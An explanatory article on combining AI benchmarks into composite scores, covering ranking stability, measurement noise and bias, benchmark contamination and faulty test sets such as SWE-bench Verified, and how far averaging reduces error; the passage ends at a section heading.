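# Combining many AI benchmarks into one evaluation: how far it stabilises model rankings, and what it costs

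## What it means to combine benchmarks, and the argument for doing so

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A school mathematics benchmark might have a thousand word problems and give one point for each correct final answer, so each model's score is a percentage. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI evaluation across several disciplines, adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically picks the data and the metric as its shared way of comparing models.

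*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that users and policymakers mostly care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a benchmark's thousand word problems, because that ability decides whether it can file taxes or teach children. One benchmark is weak evidence of such an ability, and different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, so evaluators combine them.

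### The terms, with a small example

A suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results evaluators report together or combine. Confusingly, papers often call a whole suite "a benchmark" too. A mixture is a suite that draws items from many existing benchmarks in chosen proportions and scores them as one test. Both can produce a combined score, which is one number per model computed from its results on several benchmarks.

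Here are four invented models on three invented benchmarks, with the plain average as the combined score.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 55 | 70 | 69 |
| B | 76 | 64 | 73 | 71 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 77 | 65 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 66 | 52 |

Model A does best on the maths benchmark, B on coding and C on reading. On average across the three, B ranks first, followed by A, C and D.

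Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how far two rankings agree. It runs from -1 (one ranking is the other reversed) to 1 (the rankings are identical). Kendall's version is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the coding benchmark ranks four models B, C, A, D, and the reading benchmark ranks them C, B, A, D. Of the six pairs, only B and C change order, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.33 for maths and coding, and 0 for maths and reading.

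Spearman's correlation, the other common measure, uses the difference between each model's two ranks. It is 0.8 for coding and reading. Spearman and Kendall figures are therefore not comparable, even for the same data. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) uses Kendall's name for the share of model pairs on which two rankings disagree. That share is one sixth for coding and reading, and a low number means agreement.

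Ranking stability is how little the order of models changes when items, benchmarks, weights or the set of compared models change. The invented suite has poor ranking stability. Removing the reading benchmark leaves the order as B, A, C, D, but removing coding moves A ahead of B into first place, and removing maths moves C ahead of A into second. Only D, in last place, keeps its rank whichever benchmark is removed.

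### From GLUE to the indexes of 2026

The modern practice in language modelling goes back to *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). It combined nine sentence-understanding tasks into one suite, to reward systems whose grasp of English was not tied to one task, genre or dataset. It reused old datasets because researchers already accepted them as challenging and interesting. The public leaderboard ranked systems by their average task score, and every task counted equally whatever its size. One task had 146 test items and another had 391,000, so an item in the small task affected the average roughly 2,700 times as much as an item in the large one.

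GLUE did not last long as a hard test. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, above the non-expert human average of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, added six chosen from about 30 proposals, and averaged the scores on all eight.

BIG-bench, released in 2022, was designed for breadth. Kearns gives its size as 204 tasks, from 450 authors at 132 institutions. HELM came from Stanford later the same year. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first drew up a taxonomy of what one might want to test, then chose 16 core scenarios (a scenario is a task in a given domain and language) and seven kinds of metric, one of which was accuracy. Developers had previously chosen their own tests, so the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had none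 in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions. This took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 hours of GPU time. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, rather than by average score (*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, 2023).

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and replaced all its benchmarks in 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of the old benchmarks, some models had apparently been trained on test data, and some answer keys contained mistakes. In March 2025, a staff member who posts as burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement. By then, Hugging Face had evaluated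 more than 11,000 models on it. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

As of late 2026, two organisations that specialise in measurement maintain combined scores. The research group Epoch AI places models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted to 41 benchmarks. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine numbered versions between January and November 2026, and the October revision alone removed four evaluations. Index values from January and November therefore come from different tests, unless someone reruns the older model on the current version.

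### Three ways of combining

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides any evaluation into three steps: selecting the items, scoring the model's answer to each, and aggregating the scores into one figure. Methods of combining benchmarks differ in which of these steps they change.

The oldest method leaves each benchmark as it is and averages the results. GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Open LLM Leaderboard did this, and the Artificial Analysis index does it with unequal weights. HELM's win rate is similar, but it averages the outcomes of comparisons between models instead of their scores.

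Mixing combines benchmarks at the selection step. The evaluator puts items from many benchmarks into one pool, as MixEval does, and scores the pool as a single test. The ranking can differ from the one averaging gives, because each benchmark counts in proportion to the number of items it contributes. Suppose the invented maths and coding benchmarks have 100 items each and the reading benchmark has 800. When all 1,000 items are pooled, C comes first with 73.4%, ahead of B with 72.4% and A with 69.7%. For the same answers, the average of the three benchmark scores put B first and C third.

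The third method assumes that each model has a latent capability, which can only be inferred from the pattern of its scores, and that each benchmark has a difficulty. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method to build their scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's index.

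The advantage of a fitted scale is clearest when models have been tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model E has results only in coding and reading, and its scores match C's 58 and 77. E's average is 67.5 and C's is 65, so E ranks higher only because it wasn't tested on maths. A fitted scale can account for E's missing result on a benchmark where C did badly.

### The argument in five premises

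Zhang and Hardt describe the motive for benchmark suites as the hope that a "reliable and representative picture" will emerge from many tasks. Kearns argues that machine learning researchers would be in trouble if they had only one flawed mathematics benchmark, but they have many, and with many separate measurements the estimate of the underlying ability should improve "simply by the law of large numbers". Under that law, the mean of many independent measurements approaches the expected value of a single measurement. Concluding from this that combining benchmarks ranks models better requires five premises.

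1. One benchmark's ranking contains substantial error. If it did not, there would be little to gain from adding others. Some of the error is noise, which varies from one sample of items, prompt or run to the next and shrinks with repetition. Some is bias, which pushes a model's score the same way every time. Liang and colleagues saw the accuracy of one model on one scenario swing from 30% to 80% with the details of the prompt. Hugging Face found a more persistent fault in its first leaderboard, where the test software for one mathematics benchmark cut off answers at a colon and so marked down models that wrote at length.

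2. The errors differ enough between benchmarks to cancel. A benchmark that flatters model A has to sit beside others that flatter B or C. Hugging Face's experience is a warning here too. It reported that the items of two benchmarks on its old leaderboard, one of mathematics and one of truthfulness, had found their way into some of the datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. A model trained on both would gain on both, and an average of the two would keep the gain.

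3. The benchmarks share something worth measuring. An average of unrelated abilities is still a number, and it may even be a steady one, but it would be hard to say what it is a measurement of. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number cleanly captures what models can do; they adopt one for simplicity and judge it by its results. Kearns raises a different doubt. When researchers extract the common factor behind many benchmark scores, what they get is often a stand-in for the size of the model, which anyone with access to the parameter count could have looked up.

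4. The ranking does not hang on arbitrary weights or rules. Someone has to decide how much coding counts against reading. Wang and colleagues gave SuperGLUE's tasks equal weight because they lacked "a fair criterion" for anything else, which is honest, though equal weighting is a choice like any other. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets different weights on largely the same evaluations for law, finance, healthcare and other fields. If sensible people can defend several sets of weights, the order of models should survive the change from one to another, at least for the comparisons that anyone wants to rely on.

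5. Scores can be made comparable. Ten points on one benchmark may mean much more than ten on another. Hugging Face gives an example with two models and two hard tests, one with free answers and one with two options per question. The first model scores 0 and 52, the second 10 and 40, and the raw averages of 26 and 25 favour the first. But coin-flipping earns about 50 on the two-option test, so neither model has shown any skill there. Rescale the scores so that guessing earns zero, and the second model leads with an average of 5 to almost nothing. Comparability also requires that the models took the same tests, or that the evaluator has some way to correct for the gaps.

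From these the conclusion should follow: the combined ranking is more stable than the ranking from a single benchmark, and closer to the truth.

A ranking becomes more stable as benchmarks are added if their errors cancel. Robustness to weights and scores on a common scale keep the evaluator's own choices from changing it much. None of this shows that the ranking reflects any capability. For that, the benchmarks must have the intended capability in common, and their biases must cancel as well as their noise. The condition on biases is much harder to meet.

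### Stable and correct

The conclusion therefore claims both that the ranking is stable and that it is correct. A ranking is stable if it stays much the same when someone draws a new sample of test items, drops a benchmark or adjusts the weights. It is correct if it matches the order of the models on the capability people want to know about. Evidence for stability is often wrongly presented as evidence for correctness.

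If the developer of D, the weakest of the four models in the invented suite, trained it on the answers to all three benchmarks, D might score 95 on each. It would then come first in the average, and it would stay first whichever benchmark the evaluator dropped and however the evaluator shifted the weights. The top of the ranking would be more stable than before the cheating, but it would be wrong. Adding a fourth benchmark whose answers D had also been trained on would make the ranking look even more secure.

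Zhang and Hardt point out that an evaluator can get a perfectly robust suite by copying one task many times. The copies all agree, and the suite contains no more information than the single task. Real suites are not made of copies, but a collection of English multiple-choice tests on school and university subjects has some of the same redundancy, even if nobody meant to cheat.

A ranking can also be stable but measure the wrong thing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress in language processing. When the best system passed the human average on GLUE's nine tasks, Wang and colleagues also reported results on a separate set of examples that experts had written by hand to test logic, word meaning and sentence structure. Humans scored 0.80 and the systems 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The combined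 score correctly put machines ahead of people on the nine tasks, but it misled anyone who treated it as a measure of language understanding, and averaging more runs on the same tasks would not have helped.

A ranking can be unstable without being badly wrong. If two models are equally capable, their order will flip from one sample of test items to the next, but either order is close to the truth.

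Stability and correctness also need different tests. An evaluator can check stability with the data already in hand, by deleting benchmarks or redrawing items and then computing a rank correlation between the old order and the new. Checking correctness requires evidence from outside the suite, and because nobody knows the true order of models, researchers use proxies. Hofmann and colleagues used a second benchmark aimed at the same ability. They predicted each model's rank on it from the first benchmark and counted how many places the prediction was off. They measured stability by how much a model's score fluctuated between successive training checkpoints. With 143 items per benchmark, their technique reduced this fluctuation from 17.9 to 5.5 compared with one rival method, but the error in predicted rank was almost unchanged, at 8.6 places rather than 8.7.

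## Noise and bias in a single benchmark

The case for combining benchmarks begins with the premise that a ranking from one benchmark contains substantial error. A standard formula gives the size of the noise. Bias is harder to measure because it does not show up in the spread of the scores.

### How precise a score is

The items of a benchmark are a sample. Whoever wrote 200 chemistry questions could have written 200 others, and the same model would have scored a little higher or lower on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as random draws from a large unseen pool of possible questions. The quantity of interest is then the model's average over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between that average and the score on one sample. For items that are simply right or wrong, it is

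√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of items the model got right and n is the number of items.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 200 items. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 64% to 76%. A rival that scores 67% on 200 other items from the same pool has a standard error of 3.3 points. Because the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(3.2² + 3.3²), or about 4.6 points. Two equally good models would score at least 3 points apart about half the time, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

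Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured variance on 13 benchmarks in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model ten times from scratch, changing only the random numbers it started from, and tested the copies throughout training. Here are the results for four of the benchmarks.

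| Benchmark | Items | Average 95% interval (points) | Standard deviation between the ten copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | ±8.3 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 164 | ±4.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | ±2.7 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | ±0.9 | 0.2 |

The ten copies differ only by luck, so a developer comparing two training recipes on HumanEval could see a gap of a point or two even when neither recipe is better.

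Many benchmarks for current models are closer in size to COPA than to HellaSwag. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems. With so few items, the error is large and the formula understates it. In the paper's simulations of 100-item benchmarks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves all 15 AIME problems, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero. One method the paper recommends initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 15 out of 15, it gives an interval from about 79% to nearly 100%.

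### Shared items and related items

Leaderboards usually give every model the same items, which makes comparisons more precise than the 4.6-point standard error above suggests. Items that are easy or hard for every model move both scores together, so the gap depends only on the items where the models differ. Suppose both models get 115 of the 200 items right, A alone gets another 25, B alone gets another 19, and both fail the remaining 41. A still has 70% and B 67%, and the 3-point lead comes from the 25 items only A got right against the 19 only B got right. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from these item-by-item differences, which here gives 3.3 points instead of 4.6. This requires no further testing if the evaluator has kept the result on every item, though A's lead is still smaller than one standard error.

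Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The exact number deserves little weight. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results but uses a variance that corresponds to a correlation of one third; at 0.5, about 730 items would be enough. The calculation also leaves out randomness in the models' answers. With one sampled answer per item and the amount of randomness Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, the requirement rises to nearly 3,900.

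All these figures assume that items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this dependence in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gives. The 9,622 questions are therefore about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

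Related items add less information the more alike they are. If a benchmark has m items from each source, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items from one source, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74, so ten variants of each of ten templates should be worth only about 13 independent problems. In repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The increase is larger than the formula predicts because the 100-template draws included so many of the 250 available templates that their scores varied unusually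 little. An evaluator who ignored the templates would have calculated 95% intervals that contained the right value only 51% of the time.

The loss is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects give about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random.

### Runs, prompts and settings

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it chooses each word at random from the likely ones. The effect is larger for agents, models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a task in many steps, because one different word early on can lead to a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in 12 configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best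 and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One configuration of the model DeepSWE-preview scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single run.

Scores swing much more on single tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software. On its expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in the third, while a Gemini model went from 0.10 to 0.70, so the two runs rank the models in opposite orders. Across many tasks, such swings partly cancel. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one model five times. The model passed some runs and failed others on 16 of 32 test points, but its overall index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

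Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Repeating the test reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where item difficulties are spread evenly, answering each item four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. On a benchmark of 198 items, the smallest gap that an evaluator can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per item to 7.5 with ten, which is still wider than most gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard.

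Setting a model's temperature, which controls how freely it picks less likely words, to zero reduces the randomness in its output, but Miller advises against this because it can change what the model is able to do. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, with the same software around it, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about 63.5% at both settings. Setting every model to zero for the sake of fairness would therefore have lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. Repeated runs would still have differed slightly, because the hardware and the way it batches requests also introduce small differences.

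Scores also depend on the wording and format of the questions. The large prompt effects that Liang and colleagues saw in 2022 persisted in later models. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored 78.7% when it saw the lettered options and picked a letter, and 60.6% when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each answer. Their own small models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing with lettered options, but reached 37.5% without them. Even so, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models, so a change of format can shift scores a lot while leaving most of the ranking intact.

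Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Their prompts differ, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, that spread isn't statistically significant, and repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

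Sometimes a developer's score and an independent one differ by more than chance would explain. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the difference to settings but can't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompt or temperature. A later Epoch check found no significant difference between developers' GPQA scores and its own for the top models. This is mildly reassuring, although a test on 198 questions would miss a discrepancy of a few points.

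For agents, the choice of scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, affects scores most. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An open model's score also depends on which company hosts it, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors. These problems affect newer models more than established ones, so leaderboard scores from a model's first week may reflect the host's bugs.

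A benchmark setting, such as the prompt, adds noise if the evaluator varies it and bias if the evaluator keeps it fixed. Averaging over twenty prompts removes most of the effect of any one prompt. If the evaluator uses only one fixed prompt, the score is biased against a model that handles that prompt poorly.

### Ten times more items

In an invented example, model B truly answers 72% of questions correctly and model A 70%. The grader accepts an answer only if it has the form "Answer: C". B often writes "The answer is C" instead, which lowers its expected score by 5 points to 67%. The table gives the chance that the benchmark ranks B above A if each model gets its own random sample of items.

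| | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's score | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Chance of the correct order, lenient grader | 67% | 92% |
| Chance of the correct order, strict grader | 26% | 2% |

Using ten times more items turns a weak result into a fairly reliable one if the grader is lenient, but makes the result worse if the grader is strict. With the strict grader, the large benchmark ranks the models in the wrong order almost every time, with small error bars, whereas the small one gets the order right by luck a quarter of the time.

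The grader in this example is realistic. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often failed to write its answer in the required format. Averaging over 16 runs made the score precise, but it still did not measure the model's scientific knowledge.

### The choice of tasks

A benchmark's choice of tasks can also favour a model. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that a method often looks superior because it suits the tasks researchers happened to settle on. They took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight language tasks and recalculated the ranking for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one set, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed on the order of the top three.

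They found similar results on other benchmark suites. On a suite of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. For 46 Atari games, the average correlation was about 0.49. In the Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined separately.

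Some of this reshuffling must be noise. Many of the 55 SuperGLUE models were variants of one architecture with similar abilities, and a few of the tasks, such as COPA with its 8-point interval, are small. Dehghani and colleagues didn't separate this noise from real differences between tasks, so their counts overstate how much of the reshuffling comes from the tasks themselves.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), from the researchers behind BenchHub, merged 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items and used a language model to label each item by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it depends on a particular culture. Of the English items, 65.1% fell outside the subjects that their benchmark advertised. The mix of subjects also differed widely between general-purpose benchmarks. More than half of MMLU is humanities and social science, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart is science and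 technology. Someone who compares a model's scores on the two is therefore partly comparing its performance in different subjects.

This hidden mixture affects how models rank. BenchHub tested 15 open models and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed places between science items and items about art and sports. It then built 1,000-item tests by choosing items at random, by balancing subjects, and by copying the subject mix of either MixEval or Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. It repeated each method a hundred times to separate the effect of the mixture from chance. A model's average English score moved by 3.4 points from one method to another, and just over half of the comparisons between methods showed a significant change in a model's rank. The broad order of models stayed the same, but for a hypothetical legal chatbot, a test built from suitable items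 put a different model first than the balanced test did.

Benchmarks also contain a hidden mixture of difficulties. If two models do equally well on easy items and one is far better on hard items, a benchmark of mostly easy items will show a near tie. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated item difficulties in 25 benchmarks and placed them on a scale from 0 to 1. In ten of the benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. An even spread is only a default, and a benchmark for experts should be hard. The paper also shows mathematically that if a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, a model can improve greatly within that range without its score changing, however many times anyone repeats the test.

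A benchmark may also test two different things under one name. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) examined a safety score that averaged nine tests. Seven checked whether models refused harmful requests, and two checked whether their output contained harmful language. Across 24 models, the resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of −0.016 with a ranking on newly generated harmful requests, which is essentially no agreement. Without the two language tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. The original tests were also close to saturated, with average scores of 97.5% or more, so little besides noise separated the models.

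Because these slants differ from one benchmark to another, they are the strongest reason to combine benchmarks rather than simply extend one.

### Answer keys and graders

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks for correct answers. Dehghani and colleagues cite an audit of ten widely used test sets, which found wrong labels on 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition. Correcting the labels changed the order of models, mainly among those with similar scores. They also mention SNLI, a benchmark that tests whether a system can decide if one sentence follows from another. A system could often find the official answer after reading only one of the two sentences, so even though the key was correct, a high score didn't require the ability the benchmark was supposed to test.

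Open-ended answers need a judge. Human raters vary in expertise and preferences, so a different group of raters can change which model wins. Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and others use one to play the customer in a simulated conversation. Epoch AI warns that the choice of model for either role can have a sizeable effect on the score. A grading model biased towards one writing style will apply that bias to every item.

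Coding benchmarks seem safer, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Someone still has to write the tests.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In each task, a model reads a report of a problem in a real software project and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model never sees. The benchmark became the standard measure of coding ability in announcements of new models, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

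OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests as one of two reasons. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution failed unless it happened to use that name. In another, the description covered only one bug, but the tests covered three.

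The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. It still amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, which left little room for legitimate improvement on the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

The other reason is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because the tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are on the web, and developers train models on web data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced details of the original fix or of the problem description. Given only a task's identification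 number, Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that requires an unguessable name, while a more capable model that has never seen the fix will fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release in which the project had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

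OpenAI did not estimate how much memorisation raised each model's score. The ranking can't be corrected for it, because developers use different training data and nobody outside the companies can work out the difference. If every model had gained equally, the scores would be too high but the order might still be right. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark, labelled "Flawed", in *SWE-bench Verified*. More runs would make its scores steadier, but a correct solution would still fail if it didn't use the name `get_annotation`.

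## How much error averaging removes

A second coding benchmark would probably not share SWE-bench Verified's fault of requiring the name `get_annotation`. If an evaluator averages the two benchmarks, that fault affects only half of the combined score, and the second benchmark's own faults may favour different models. The second premise of the argument for pooling is that errors differ in this way between benchmarks and so cancel. How much error remains depends on the number of benchmarks and how strongly their errors are correlated.

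### The variance of an average

Take one model and k benchmarks scored on the same scale, and write each score as the model's true ability plus an error. Suppose every error has variance s², so that s is its typical size, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is the sum of the k variances (s² each) and the k(k − 1) covariances (rs² each), divided by k²:

(ks² + k(k − 1)rs²) / k² = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

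The factor 1 + (k − 1)r also applies to related items within a benchmark; here, benchmarks take the place of items. Here is the typical error that remains when s is 4 points.

| Benchmarks averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

If the errors are independent, averaging ten benchmarks cuts the error by more than two thirds. If the correlation between errors is r = 0.3, ten benchmarks reduce the error only as much as about 2.7 independent ones would, and the error cannot fall below s√r, or 2.2 points, where s is the error of a single benchmark. Going from ten benchmarks to forty costs four times as much and reduces the error by less than 0.2 points.

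Suppose model A is truly 3 points better than model B, and the two models' errors are independent of each other and normally distributed. A single benchmark ranks A above B 70% of the time. Averaging ten benchmarks raises this to 95% if r is 0, but only to 81% if r is 0.3. With r at 0.3, adding more benchmarks can't raise the figure above 83%.

As with shared items, difficulty that affects every model alike leaves the order unchanged, as long as every model took the benchmark.

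Noise from the choice of items or from random variation between runs is independent across benchmarks, so averaging divides it by roughly the square root of the number of benchmarks. Correlated errors come from bias, and averaging doesn't remove them. If ten benchmarks share a strict grader or a prompt format that puts one model at a disadvantage, that model's average score keeps the whole loss. The average also keeps any gain from training on several of the benchmarks.

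### Shared ability and shared error

Scores on different benchmarks usually correlate strongly, but that correlation is not r, the correlation between the benchmarks' errors. Good models do well on most benchmarks, and averaging is meant to measure this common ability. A bias shared across benchmarks also makes scores correlate, so the correlation alone can't separate ability from bias.

Suppose that many models' scores on any two benchmarks in a suite have a correlation of 0.69. Ability could vary between models with a standard deviation of 6 points, while each benchmark adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The shared variance is then 36 out of a total of 52, which gives 0.69. With the same independent error, the correlation would also be 0.69 if ability accounted for only 27 of the shared variance and the other 9 came from a bias that follows a model from benchmark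 to benchmark, such as skill at multiple-choice formats, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

Both explanations predict the same scores, so deleting and reshuffling benchmarks within the suite cannot show which is right. As the suite grows, the average approaches ability under the first explanation, but under the second it approaches ability plus bias, and its correlation with ability never exceeds 0.87.

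Data on individual items and on each model's origin can help a little in separating error from capability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and compared six theories of how the leaderboard's benchmarks relate, ranging from six separate abilities to a single general one. Under every theory, it found substantial non-random error unrelated to the capability of interest. Who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to ranking, more than the model's architecture did. This may be because some contributors build better models or because some tune theirs to the leaderboard, and the 9% figure doesn't separate the two. It also reflects differences in documentation and in unrecorded training data.

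### These benchmarks, or others like them

Evaluators can use a table of scores to rank models on the benchmarks it covers, or to estimate how those models would rank on a new sample of benchmarks of the same kind.

In the invented suite of maths, coding and reading, model A beat B in maths, though B had the higher average. Statisticians use the word "interaction" for the part of a score that remains after allowing for the model's general level and the benchmark's general difficulty. If someone cares only about these three benchmarks, the interaction is part of the result, and the only error is the noise inside each benchmark. If they want to know about maths, coding and reading in general, the interaction also counts as error, because part of A's lead may be an accident of this particular maths benchmark.

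The two questions need different calculations. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) addresses the first by redrawing the test items within each task, with replacement, and recalculating the average over the tasks. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval. The list of tasks stays fixed throughout, so answering the second question requires redrawing the benchmarks too.

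*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) simulated the ranking of six versions of multilingual language models, treating languages as benchmarks. When the languages stayed fixed, the ranking was the same in every simulation, which made third place look settled. When the simulation redrew the languages as well, one model took third place in 44% of 5,000 draws and another in 54%. Differences between languages were by far the largest source of variation.

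Resampling tasks in groups rather than individually can make a ranking look more certain. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) sorted the models on SWE-bench Verified into tiers. It put 13 models in the top tier when it resampled tasks freely, 12 when it kept each software project's share of tasks fixed, and only 4 when it resampled whole projects. The tier may have shrunk because a shift that affects every model equally cancels out when models are compared. But SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects, a small number to resample, so the last result may be unreliable.

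The second question applies to most leaderboards, because people read them as evidence about models in general. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treated four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds as samples from larger sets and estimated the combined ranking's reliability on a scale from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the four benchmarks could be nearly useless for ranking models or very good at it. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up about 59% of the random variation. With twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected reliability was only 0.51.

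### Benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds

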